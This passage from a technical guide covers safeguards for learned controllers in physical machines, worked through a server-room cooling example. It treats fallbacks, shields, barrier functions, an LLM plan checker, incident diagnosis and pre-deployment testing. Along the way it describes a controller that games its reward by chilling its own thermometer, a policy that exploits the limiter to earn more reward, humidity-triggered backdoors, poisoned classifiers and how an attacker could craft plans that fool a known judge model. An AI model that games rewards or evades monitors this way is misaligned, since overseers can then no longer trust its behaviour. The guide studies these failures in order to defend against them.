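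A CUSUM test would tighten the server-room check further. Suppose δ is 1 kW, the program takes a reading every minute, and the alarm sounds when *S* exceeds 5. A steady residual of 2 kW, which never triggers the simple threshold, adds 1 to the total each minute and sets off the alarm on the sixth reading. To stay hidden indefinitely, the attacker has to keep the residual within 1 kW, which allows only 1 degree of warming.

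Some attackers can also imitate a plant's natural noise or exploit properties of its control system without changing the residual. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes active checks against them, which add sensors or vary the commands to see how the plant responds. For example, the server room's operators could add 2 kW of cooling for 7 minutes at random times. The temperature should fall by about 0.8 degrees, but the readings would not show this drop if an intruder were replaying yesterday's data. The check would not detect a cold pack, which lowers every reading by the same amount without changing the drop. The extra cooling also uses power and disturbs the room, so active checks work best alongside the heat meter.

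### Handing control to something simpler

Checking readings cannot help if the readings are true and the command is bad. The simplest limit on commands is a list of what the machine may do in each mode. Mertoguno and colleagues give the example of a ship with separate modes for steaming, port and maintenance. The crew can drop anchor in port but not while steaming at speed, and can replace a controller's software only in maintenance mode. In the server room, a similar rule could lock the vent except during maintenance.

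A fixed list is less useful for commands whose effect depends on current conditions. In the server room, turning off the cooling for five minutes is harmless at 24 °C, because the room warms only to 27 °C. If the room is already at 29 °C, the same command takes it past 30 °C.

The Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, handles such commands with three components: a high-performance controller, which may be a learned one, that normally runs the machine; a simple fallback controller; and a monitor that decides which controller is in charge. Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the monitor allows a command if the machine would still be in a recoverable condition afterwards, and doesn't need to work out whether the command is correct.

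Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha says that engineers have to verify in any such design that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults they have assumed.

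### Calculating a cut-out for the server room

A thermal cut-out is about the smallest version of this arrangement. Suppose the server room has one with its own sensor, which neither the controller nor the vent can reach. At 27 °C it disconnects the learned controller and switches on a backup cooler, which takes 4 minutes to start cooling. The room stores 14 kW-minutes of heat per degree, so 14 kW of surplus heat would warm it by one degree in a minute.

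The worst command the learned controller can give is no cooling at all. At 27 °C the equipment gives off 10 kW and the walls leak 3 kW, which leaves a surplus of 7 kW, so the room warms at

7 / 14 = 0.5 degrees per minute.

As the room gets warmer, the walls leak more heat and the room warms more slowly. Over the 4 minutes, it warms by less than 2 degrees and so stays below 29 °C, under the damage limit of 30 °C. A more exact calculation gives a peak of 28.7 °C. The remaining margin covers some error in the cut-out's sensor, which could read 1.6 degrees low without the room reaching 30 °C.

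Engineers should calculate the trip temperature from the worst possible command, even if the controller has never given it. If the records showed that the controller had never removed less than 3 kW, an engineer who relied on them might set the trip temperature to 29 °C, because with 3 kW of cooling the room would reach only 29.5 °C before the backup started. If a backdoor or a software fault then stopped the cooling completely, the room would reach 30.2 °C. The right trip temperature also depends on the equipment. If the cooling unit could run in reverse and add 6 kW of heat, even the 27 °C setting would be too late, and the room would again reach 30.2 °C.

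The cut-out also needs a rule for handing control back. If it handed control back as soon as the room fell to 26.9 °C, a faulty controller would trip it again within a minute or so, and the two would alternate all day. A lower return point, such as 25 °C, prevents rapid switching. If the controller trips the cut-out repeatedly, someone should leave the controller disconnected until they know why.

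### A fallback on real machines

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tested the arrangement on a rotary pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright. A small neural network balanced the pole, with a conventional controller as the fallback.

The researchers first worked out a region of positions and speeds from which the fallback could bring the pole back upright. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated an index that was 0 when the pole was upright and still, and 1 at the edge of that region. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when it fell below 0.1. It also checked for late outputs from the network. When someone gave the pole a strong push, the pole began to lose its balance under the network's control, the fallback recovered it, and the network took over again.

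The network ran in a separate part of the computer and could reach the sensors and motor only through the protected part. This met Sha's first requirement, because the monitor would still check every command sent by an intruder who took over the network's software. The system narrowly met the second requirement, as a complete cycle, including the network's answer, took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

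Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor checked only the pole's current condition, although a guarantee requires predicting the next one, because a single bad command could carry the pole past the recoverable region. They left the prediction out to save computing time and never saw a command do this. Their estimate of the region was also cautious, and simulations with slightly altered physical parameters found no point on its boundary from which the fallback failed. This is reasonable evidence for a laboratory pendulum, but an attacker would try to cause a failure that never occurred in tests.

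They also fitted the system to a wheeled rover that drove down a corridor with obstacles. The monitor used lidar distances, and they report that the fallback dealt with unsafe behaviour there too.

The larger the region from which engineers can prove recovery, the more freedom the learned controller has. If that region is small, the monitor has to step in often, even when the machine is not in danger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by using several fallback controllers and calculating a region for the current conditions while the robot runs. The paper reports that the robot stayed safe when faults were injected.

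### Shields and barrier functions

A shield makes smaller corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that can sit before the policy, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the policy, where it replaces only the unsafe actions.

An action can look safe but lead to a state where no safe action remains, so a definition of safety has to account for later states too. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller can stay within safe states forever, whatever its surroundings do. A program finds these states by treating the problem as a game against the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this calculation once, before training, and in one of its examples assumes an opponent trying to catch the policy. Planning for the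 worst behavior of everything outside the controller follows the same principle as planning for the worst possible command.

Control barrier functions do a similar job for quantities that change continuously. The engineers choose a function *h* that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

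rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*,

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller. At the limit *h* is zero, so the margin can't shrink at all, and a machine that starts in the safe region never leaves it. If the policy's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it.

For the server room, the margin is *h* = 30 − *T*. With *c* kilowatts of cooling, the surplus heat is 34 − *T* − *c*, so the room warms at (34 − *T* − *c*)/14 degrees per minute. If α is 0.1 per minute, the condition becomes

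(34 − *T* − *c*)/14 ≤ 0.1 × (30 − *T*), or *c* ≥ 0.4*T* − 8.

The table compares this filter with a shield that acts once a minute and blocks only commands that would take the room above 30 °C before the shield acts again.

| Room temperature | Least cooling the shield allows | Least cooling the barrier function allows |
|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 0 kW | 1.6 kW |
| 27 °C | 0 kW | 2.8 kW |
| 29 °C | 0 kW | 3.6 kW |
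| 29.8 °C | 1.4 kW | 3.9 kW |
| 30 °C | 4 kW | 4 kW |

The shield does not change the controller's commands until the last moment, and then changes them sharply. The barrier function starts limiting commands earlier and tightens the limit gradually, though a larger α would make it behave more like the shield. Both end at the 4 kW minimum from the hazard analysis.

The guarantee holds only if the machine can always carry out at least one permitted command. If wear reduced the cooling unit to 3 kW, no command would satisfy the filter's safety condition above 27.5 °C. Engineers need to check that a permitted command would still be available even in the equipment's weakest possible state.

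A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from doing its job. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, warn that barrier functions can make a machine with a well-behaved controller circle endlessly, move away without limit or stop in the wrong place. For example, a robot might stop permanently in front of an obstacle because every permitted movement takes it away from its goal. The team removed some of these unwanted stopping points in simulated obstacle-avoidance problems by adjusting the controller and the filter together. Jäger and colleagues add that safety filters can cause chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth.

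Recent work has tested these filters on hardware. *ORN-CBF* (2025) trained a barrier function on synthetic data and ran it on a wheeled robot among randomly placed obstacles. The filter checked commands 200 times a second and did significantly better than controllers that plan a short distance ahead. The same approach steered a small quadcopter with four laser distance sensors around obstacles. However, each method had only ten runs on the wheeled robot, and even ten runs without a collision would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as about 26%.

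Barrier functions are harder to build for a policy that works from camera images, because nobody can write the safety margin as a formula. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a method for learning the margin from labelled recordings. The researchers deliberately trained the policy on unsafe demonstrations as well as safe ones, and without a filter it stayed safe only 41% of the time. Their filter kept it safe with corrections that were on average 45% smaller than those of a comparable filter without a barrier condition. The experiments covered simulation and hardware. Because the margin is learned, it brings back some of the uncertainty that a simple fallback is supposed to remove.

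### Checking a robot's plan one step at a time

A household robot could throw away someone's medicine without violating any formula for temperature or distance, because every movement is physically safe. The PROTEA system uses a language model to judge the meaning of a plan.

Altaweel and colleagues designed it for plans whose harmful steps are far apart. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, move the cup to a table and later use it to serve coffee, with many harmless actions in between. In Patel's example, the robot puts medication into a cardboard box and later receives an instruction to throw the box away. PROTEA works through the plan as follows:

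1. It removes every object that the plan doesn't use from the description of the surroundings.
2. It gives the judge the next action, the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far, and asks whether the action is malicious.
3. If the judge says yes, the robot stops.
4. Otherwise a second request to the language model updates the state of the objects, for example by recording that the cup now contains bleach, and the check moves on to the next action.

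To test the step-by-step check, the researchers took 750 ordinary household plans from a simulator and made harmful versions by inserting 91 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on. They compared this check with a simpler one, in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught.

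| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, the step-by-step check caught about the same share of harmful plans as the whole-plan check but raised many more false alarms. The judges flagged harmless actions seen in isolation, such as walking towards a bin. The other three models did much worse with whole plans, with recall of 78.7%, 53.2% and 50.7%. The step-by-step check helped them substantially, even with the best-hidden harm. A company should therefore test both methods with its chosen model. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may give different results.

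The precision figures would be much lower in a real home, where harmful plans are rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. The judge would raise about 50 false alarms for each harmful plan it caught, and the owner would probably switch it off.

In the physical demonstration, a robot arm on a wheeled base carried out one of the harmful plans and dropped a medicine container into a bin. The researchers did not report how well PROTEA detects such plans on a real machine. The harmful plans were also not written to fool a particular judge. An attacker who knew which model was the judge could look for wording that it accepts, just as attackers design patches around a known defence. A plan checker is therefore best used alongside hard limits on force, speed and temperature, which do not depend on a model's output.

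### How limits fail

A limiter can fail when its information is wrong. Suppose the barrier function in the server room reads the same thermometer as the controller, and a cold pack makes that thermometer read 7 degrees low. A controller that always requests as little cooling as possible could then let the room settle at 32 °C. The thermometer would read 25 °C, the filter would require only 2 kW of cooling, and its condition would hold at every moment. A cold pack on the cut-out's sensor would be worse, because the cut-out would not trip until the room reached 34 °C. PROTEA has the same weakness because it relies on a description of the surroundings. If the robot's vision model mistakes a doll for an apple, a plan to cut the apple looks harmless.

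*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) identifies when a car's safety monitor may use information from a learned component. The monitor looks for obstacles with a conventional lidar program and brakes if the learned system has missed one. The paper proves that the monitor can use the learned system's lane markings without weakening its protection against missed obstacles, because finding lanes and finding obstacles are independent tasks. The monitor must not use anything that the learned obstacle detector depends on, since one fault could then cause errors in both. For the same reason, the server room's cut-out should not get its temperature readings from a program that also prepares readings for the controller.

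Even that proof holds only if the sensors work, the brakes respond and no obstacles are moving towards the car, so it does not protect against a false lidar signal. Residual checks on the limiter's own sensor can provide some of that protection.

A fallback can also be dangerous. If the server room's backup cooler could remove only 3 kW, the cut-out would trip on time but the room would still settle at 31 °C. Bansal and colleagues extended an earlier design whose fallback could only bring the car to a full stop, which avoids the obstacle ahead but may surprise the driver behind. A drone that responds to every fault by cutting its motors will fall. An attacker who knows about a weak fallback may trigger it, for instance by warming the cut-out's sensor, so engineers should test the fallback as thoroughly as if it ran the machine every day.

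Limits also reduce performance, often when nothing is wrong. The earlier car monitor treated an obstacle anywhere in its view as being in the car's path. The newer version uses lane markings to brake for obstacles in the car's lane, only release the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignore the rest. Bansal and colleagues also made the monitor report which limit a command would break, so that the learned system can propose another command before the monitor overrides it. They tested these two improvements separately, in simulation.

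A policy trained with the limiter switched on may be helpless if the limiter fails, because it has never had to avoid danger itself. There are still good reasons to train with the limiter. *FAITH* (2026) found that policies trained through the safety filter earned more reward, because they adapted to its corrections, and were slightly safer than policies trained without it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* counts it as a benefit that a shielded policy can concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid danger.

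A policy may even learn to exploit the limiter to earn more reward. Suppose the limiter in a server room starts a backup cooler, which holds the room at 24 °C until a technician resets it, and the reward does not count the backup cooler's electricity. The policy can stop cooling, wait for the limiter to trip and then score 0, compared with −10 for cooling the room itself. The servers are safe, but the backup cooler now does the everyday cooling, and if it breaks down, the room will heat up to 34 °C.

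The engineers can close this loophole by including the backup's electricity in the reward and subtracting, say, 5 points whenever the cut-out trips. The trick then scores −15, and cooling the room is again the better choice. They should also run the finished policy in the simulator with the limiter switched off to find out how much of its good behaviour depends on the limiter.

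## Finding the cause of a failure and responding to it

A thermal cut-out trips the same way whether the controller chilled its own thermometer, a visitor left a cold pack next to the thermometer, or the thermometer wore out. Before reconnecting the controller, staff need to know which of these happened, and some of the evidence may disappear within minutes.

### The first steps after an alarm

The work after an alarm goes in this order:

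1. Move the machine to its fallback controller and keep the learned one disconnected.
2. Save the logs and a copy of the running model before anyone restarts a computer.
3. Read an instrument that the controller cannot influence, such as a hand-held thermometer.
4. Photograph the machine and its surroundings before anyone tidies up.
5. Look for the cause.

A fallback has to suit the situation. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then hit the same person. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes how the robotaxi began a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk and dragged the pedestrian, who was underneath it. Several sensors had detected signs of a person there, but the software did not recognise the situation. The car also moved almost at once, so the remote assistance team had no time to assess the scene.

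Switching to the fallback can also destroy evidence. Suppose the server room's backup controller turns the vent away from the thermometer as soon as it takes over. The thermometer then reads correctly again, and an engineer who arrives ten minutes later finds nothing wrong. The cut-out should therefore save every reading and actuator position when it trips.

The stored model file may differ from the model that was running, because some components keep learning after installation and an intruder can alter a model in memory. Switching the computer off usually erases that memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that rebuilds a model from a snapshot of a computer's main and graphics memory. The tool recovered all 30 models tested.

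They also simulated an investigation into a car that had misread a road sign, using sign classifiers they had slowly poisoned while the classifiers were still learning. A method that inspects a recovered model's inner workings found the backdoor in every poisoned model, with four false alarms. It took about an hour and a half per model, plus up to six hours to recover the model. A method limited to sending the model inputs and reading its outputs found none of the backdoors and took about two days per model. The researchers compared only one method of each kind, so the gap may be smaller with others, but the result is a good reason to save the memory first.

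### What the logs have to contain

CISA recommends logging an AI component's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. If the server-room controller shared a login with the technicians, investigators could not tell from the log whether the controller or a technician had turned the vent. Investigating a physical system also requires other records.

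| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Reading at the sensor, and reading the controller received | Did someone change it on the way? |
| Command the policy requested, command after the limiter, and measured response | Did the policy, the limiter or the equipment go wrong? |
| Version and digital fingerprint of the model and any soft prompt | Was the approved version running? |
| Every intervention by the limiter | Had the controller been pushing against its limits for weeks? |
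| Camera images from before the failure | Was a patch, a sign or an odd object in view? |
| Repairs, recalibrations and updates | What changed shortly before the failure? |

The logs should go to a computer that neither the controller nor its usual operators can alter. Uncompressed video from one modest camera can fill 100 gigabytes in an hour, so a robot might keep only the last ten minutes in full and save them permanently when an alarm sounds.

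*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how records of a system's measurements can help distinguish faults from attacks. The study examined software that manages small power sources such as rooftop solar panels, and compared each measurement at the device, in the network message and in the program's log. If the value at the device differs from the other two, someone has probably changed the message. If all three show the same abnormal value, a fault is more likely. If the three match but the program's later results differ from what its code should produce, an intruder may have altered the program's memory.

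The method identified the right cause in four of five scripted incidents. In the fifth, the equipment was faulty and an attacker had also changed the message slightly, but the method reported only the attack. Engineers who acted only on that report would have secured the network and left the fault in place. The five incidents illustrate the reasoning but are too few to estimate an error rate.

*Emulation and detection of physical faults and cyber-attacks on building energy systems* (2024) reports that methods based on physical behaviour alone also fail to tell attacks from faults in building equipment. Adding network traffic analysis gave an average accuracy of 90.2% on a test bed with real controllers. But its example attacks flood the network or restart a device, which leaves traces in the traffic. A cold pack placed against a thermometer leaves none, because the thermometer, the message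 and the log all show the same wrong temperature.

### Working through the server room

Suppose the server room has the adjustable vent, a humidity sensor and the cut-out that trips at 27 °C. The cut-out has tripped, and a hand-held thermometer confirms that the room was too hot. The table lists the evidence that each of five possible causes would leave.

| Cause | Controller's thermometer at the trip | Vent at the trip | Thermometer error with the vent turned away | Replay in a clean simulator |
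|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 20 °C | Aimed at the thermometer | None | Controller chills the thermometer again |
| Cold pack, still there | 20 °C | Air spread evenly | 7 degrees low | Controller cools the room properly |
| Cold pack, since removed | 20 °C | Air spread evenly | None | Controller cools the room properly |
| Slow drift | 24 °C | Air spread evenly | 3 degrees low | Controller cools the room properly |
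| Backdoor | 27 °C | Air spread evenly | None | Controller cools properly unless the humidity reads 0% |

Cold air aimed at the thermometer points to reward hacking, while evenly spread air and a suddenly false reading point to spoofing. If the reading drifts slowly, the controller has time to hold the reported temperature at 24 °C while the true temperature rises, so the cut-out trips when the error reaches 3 degrees. The log of heat removed would show a gradual fall from 10 kW to 7 kW. With the backdoor, the thermometer reads correctly and the controller simply stops cooling.

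If the culprit has removed the cold pack, the evidence in the table would look the same as if an intruder had changed the reading on the network. A record kept inside the thermometer could distinguish the two, since it would show 20 °C if a cold pack was used and 27 °C if the reading was changed on the network. Without that record, the engineers may never know which happened. They can still protect both the thermometer and the network, which costs more than one repair but doesn't require them to guess the cause.

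### Replaying the policy

In a replay, engineers run the saved policy in a trusted simulator with untampered sensors. The simulated vent must be able to chill the thermometer, as the real one can, or the fault may not appear.

If the bad behaviour returns, it comes from the policy, so reward hacking is likely but not proven. Engineers can then score the behaviour under both the reward the training program used and the signed original. Proper cooling scores −10 under both in this table.

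| Behaviour in the replay | Score under the reward used | Score under the signed original | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chills the thermometer and removes 3 kW | −3 | −3 | Reward hacking |
| Removes no heat | −5 | −50 | Someone altered the reward |
| Removes no heat | −50 | −50 | A backdoor or poor training |

Training favours behaviour that scores −10 over behaviour that scores −50, so the reward cannot explain the failure in the last row.

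If the behaviour does not recur when replayed in the simulator, the policy may still be at fault. A failure that occurs in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 replays, and about a 5% chance of not appearing in 150. The simulator may also lack whatever triggered the behaviour.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) narrows down the cause of a vehicle accident by re-running it in simulation with changes to the software and the physical conditions. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) notes that this requires a scenario that engineers can reconstruct. Its own method, designed for heavy vehicles, ranks possible causes from the incident recording alone. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) also analyses accident recordings. A ranked list can help engineers decide where to look first, but a replay that makes the failure appear and disappear is stronger evidence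 of the cause.

### Looking for tampering and triggers

Engineers should compare the fingerprint of the running model with that of the signed copy. If the model is not supposed to learn during operation, a mismatch suggests that someone replaced or altered it. A match does not rule out a problem that the supplier introduced before the model was signed.

To find a trigger, engineers can search the logs for a condition that is present in every failure and rare otherwise. Suppose the logs record 10,000 conditions, each present 1% of the time. Two unrelated failures would share about one condition by chance, because 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. Three unrelated failures would share only 0.01 on average, so a condition common to all three deserves a test. If the failures in a server room's cooling system all occurred when the humidity reading was 0%, the engineers would set the humidity to 0% in a simulation,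 change nothing else, and see whether the cooling stops.

If the machine has a camera, inspectors should also check photographs of the scene for patches, printed instructions and altered signs, then run the saved images through the model again with the suspicious object covered. They should also test the images with a plain picture of the same size in place of the object, since any unfamiliar object can disturb a robot. In a simulated investigation, Oygenblik and colleagues reconstructed a backdoor's trigger from the recovered model and matched it to a mark on a photographed road sign.

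An object can mislead a model without being a deliberate attack. Feng and colleagues describe a Tesla that braked hard because its driving software recognised a stop sign on a roadside billboard. The advertiser presumably was not trying to make the car brake. The software needs the same correction either way, but only a deliberate attack calls for a search for the person responsible.

### Ordinary faults as the rival explanation

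Investigators should consider ordinary faults as possible causes throughout the investigation. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* cites a study that sorted 499 bugs in two self-driving programs into 13 root causes, spread from perception to control. It also cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, which found that failures often involved several components even when the mistake was in a single file.

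Worn sensors are especially easy to confuse with spoofed ones because the control loop hides both kinds of error in the same way. Chahine and colleagues detected errors of 2 °C almost perfectly on a standard set of building faults by comparing related sensors. Their method can also separate sensor faults from mechanical ones, but it cannot distinguish false readings caused by wear from those caused by a person. The National Academies list distinguishing a faulty sensor from a hacked one as an open question for building controls. Zhang, Keliris and colleagues (2021) also described separating a steady sensor error from an attack that replays old readings as an open problem.

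Diagnosis should also take into account how common each cause is. Suppose thermometers at a company's sites develop 50 ordinary faults for every case of tampering, and that every case of tampering begins with a sudden drop in the reading, while only 2% of ordinary faults do. Ordinary faults and tampering then produce equal numbers of sudden drops, so seeing one raises the chance of tampering from about 2% to 50%. That is high enough to justify inspecting the thermometer, but too low to accuse anyone.

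The model can also become outdated while every sensor works. CISA calls this model drift and warns that changes to a production process can cause it. In the server room, new equipment might give off more heat than any equipment in the controller's training. The sensor readings would be accurate, the vent would point into the room, and the fault would recur only in a replay that used the new heat load.

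### Choosing the remedy

| Cause | Remedy | What would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Change the reward or the equipment, then retrain | A new thermometer in the same place |
| False signal at the sensor | Repair and protect the sensor, and add an independent one | Retraining on the same reward |
| Reading altered on the network | Remove the intruder and protect the messages | A new thermometer |
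| Backdoor or altered reward | Rebuild from trusted data, rewards and simulators | More training of the same model |
| Replaced model file | Restore the signed copy and close the intruder's route | A new reward |
| Worn or drifting sensor | Recalibrate or replace it, and check it more often | A lock on the door |
| Changed conditions | Retrain on current data | Restoring an old copy |

CISA advises operators to maintain a known good state, so that they know when to restore a system from a backup. A backup made after the poisoning will bring the backdoor back. Retraining may take weeks, and CISA warns that people who rely on AI can forget how to run equipment without it. The response plan should therefore cover how to bypass or replace the learned component, and staff should practise doing so.

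After the repair, the engineers should repeat the test that identified the cause. For example, if they changed the reward because of the vent, the retrained policy should not interfere with the thermometer in the same replay.

### Two wrong diagnoses

A 2017 attack on a Saudi oil refinery shows the danger of mistaking an attack for a fault. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) describes how intruders planted malicious software, later named Triton, in the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. In June they accidentally tripped one of these controllers, which stopped the refinery. The supplier's engineers blamed a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted after a week.

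The intruders kept their access for two more months. In August their software tripped six safety controllers and stopped the refinery for another ten days, losing it about $938,000 in revenue. Nobody was hurt, though the security company Dragos believes the attack could have killed people. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, one of the responders calls the June investigation "insufficient". The refinery case involved no learned component, but engineers could make the same mistake with one if they blamed a drifting thermometer and never looked for an intruder.

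A fault can also be mistaken for an attack, as happened in Illinois in 2011 after a pump at a small water utility burnt out. A state intelligence centre reported that an intruder using a Russian internet address had switched the control system on and off, and the report leaked to the press. ICS-CERT, the US government team that handled industrial cyber incidents, and the FBI sent people to the site to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect logs. They found no evidence of an intrusion, according to ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011). Thirteen days after the state centre's report, ICS-CERT was still trying to find out why the pump had failed. Customers were unaffected, but a false alarm like this takes experts away from the real fault.

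Zhang and colleagues point out that a plant can sometimes tolerate a small sensor fault, while an attack on the same sensor might require a complete shutdown. Leaving the learned controller disconnected is therefore safer when the cause is uncertain, provided the fallback can control the plant. Investigators can also legitimately report that the cause is unknown, which is more useful to the next investigator than a confident guess.

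### Who has to be told

The operators, the safety team and the security team should hear about a failure at once, because each holds part of the evidence. The supplier also needs to know, because other customers may have the same model. However, a supplier's diagnosis can be wrong, as in the refinery case.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, these include death, serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as a link to the AI system is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement and certain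 other serious incidents. A provider that is still diagnosing the failure can send an incomplete report and add to it later. A company that only uses the system has to inform the provider.

Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that date may have changed. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that an amendment moved the duties in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but another law firm, Pinsent Masons, listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules when it described the planned delay. Providers should get legal advice before assuming that the later date applies to reporting. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a report template that providers can use to prepare. Other laws, for example on vehicles, workplaces or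 cybersecurity, may impose separate duties.

### What published records contain

Public records of incidents are rarely detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the diagnosis. ICS-CERT's bulletin on the water pump is two pages long and contains no log data. It names the utility only because the story had already leaked, and describes doing so as "highly unusual". It also mentions a US programme that shields information about critical infrastructure from freedom-of-information requests. That protection encourages companies to share information with the government, but it also keeps the details from other engineers.

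Cruise released much more after the robotaxi crash, including an outside investigation with a technical analysis of the cause, but the published version of that analysis is redacted. Idaho National Laboratory's study of the refinery attack draws on public sources and lists 20 techniques the attackers used and 46 signs that staff might have noticed. None of these three records describes reward hacking or an adversarial attack on a learned component.

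Researchers who want to test diagnostic methods therefore have few real incidents with known causes, and often have to stage their own. A company could help by publishing the model's version, the readings before the failure, the limiter's interventions and the tests that ruled out other causes. It could do this without naming the site.

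## Judging whether the system is safe and secure enough to deploy

Because so few incidents are public, an assessor can't look up how often similar machines have failed. The decision to deploy depends mostly on tests, which the developers usually choose themselves. The assessor therefore has to know what each kind of evidence proves and what would make it worthless.

### What a count of clean runs proves

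Suppose a machine fails in a share *p* of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the machine fails in fewer than about 1 run in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. If the machine fails once during the test, the same claim requires about 4,700 runs in total.

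A robot that fails on 1 in 1,000 jobs and does 200 jobs a day would fail every five days on average. Showing that accidents are rarer than this requires far more testing. To show that a car has a serious collision less than once in a million kilometres, its developers would need to drive it about 3 million kilometres without one.

Runs on real equipment are seldom independent. In a three-month trial like those by Luo and colleagues, a learned controller that works on alternate days and acts every five minutes makes about 13,000 decisions. But decisions made on the same day share the same weather and much the same load, so a fault that appears only in hot weather may affect hundreds of them or none. It is safer to count days, in which case 45 days without a failure show only that the controller fails on fewer than about 6% of days.

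The result also applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. For example, the server-room controller's backdoor stops the cooling when the humidity sensor reads 0%. If a passing sensor fault produces that reading in 1 run in 100,000, a test of 3,000 runs has about a 3% chance of including it. A clean result would fairly describe ordinary use, where the backdoor hardly ever matters, but an attacker who can make the sensor read 0% can cause the failure every time.

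Developers can unintentionally undermine the test by running it on many versions of a policy and presenting only one that passes. Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 runs, and put each through the 3,000-run test. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. That version's clean record would prove very little. An assessor should ask how many versions were tested and require a fresh set of runs for the one that will go into service.

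### Searching for failures

Falsification is a search for conditions in which a machine breaks a stated requirement. The search program needs a number that shows how close each run came to failure. For the server room, this could be the safety margin, which is 30 °C minus the highest temperature in the run. The program varies the conditions, keeps the changes that shrink the margin, and has found a failure when the margin drops below zero.

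The thermal cut-out trips at 27 °C and starts a backup cooler. The table applies to the case where the learned controller has stopped cooling completely.

| Cut-out's sensor | Delay before the backup cools | Highest temperature | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4 minutes | 28.7 °C | 1.3 degrees |
| 1 degree low | 4 minutes | 29.5 °C | 0.5 degrees |
| Accurate | 6 minutes | 29.4 °C | 0.6 degrees |
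| 1 degree low | 6 minutes | 30.1 °C | −0.1 degrees |

The cut-out survives either fault alone but not both together. Pass/fail results alone would not reveal this, because the first three runs all pass. If each fault is present in 1% of runs, independently of the other, 3,000 random runs have a 26% chance of including the combination. A falsification program would probably find the combination within a few runs, because the margin shrinks with each fault.

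Adaptive stress testing also accounts for how likely the conditions are. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it to look for near-collisions in simulations of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. A program chooses disturbances one step at a time. It is rewarded for bringing the simulated machine closer to failure and for choosing likely disturbances, so it tends to find the most probable route to an accident. In the server room, the two faults occur together in 1 run in 10,000. An 8-minute delay would also push the temperature just over 30 °C, but if that happens in only 1 run in 100,000, the engineers should deal with the double fault first.

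These probabilities don't apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose which disturbance to cause. Someone who puts a cold pack on the cut-out's sensor can make it read 1 degree low whenever they like, so the chance of overheating rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A colder pack would cause overheating without a second fault. Testers should therefore run the search once for accidents, weighting each disturbance by its likelihood, and again for attacks, including every disturbance an attacker could cause, however unlikely it is to happen by accident.

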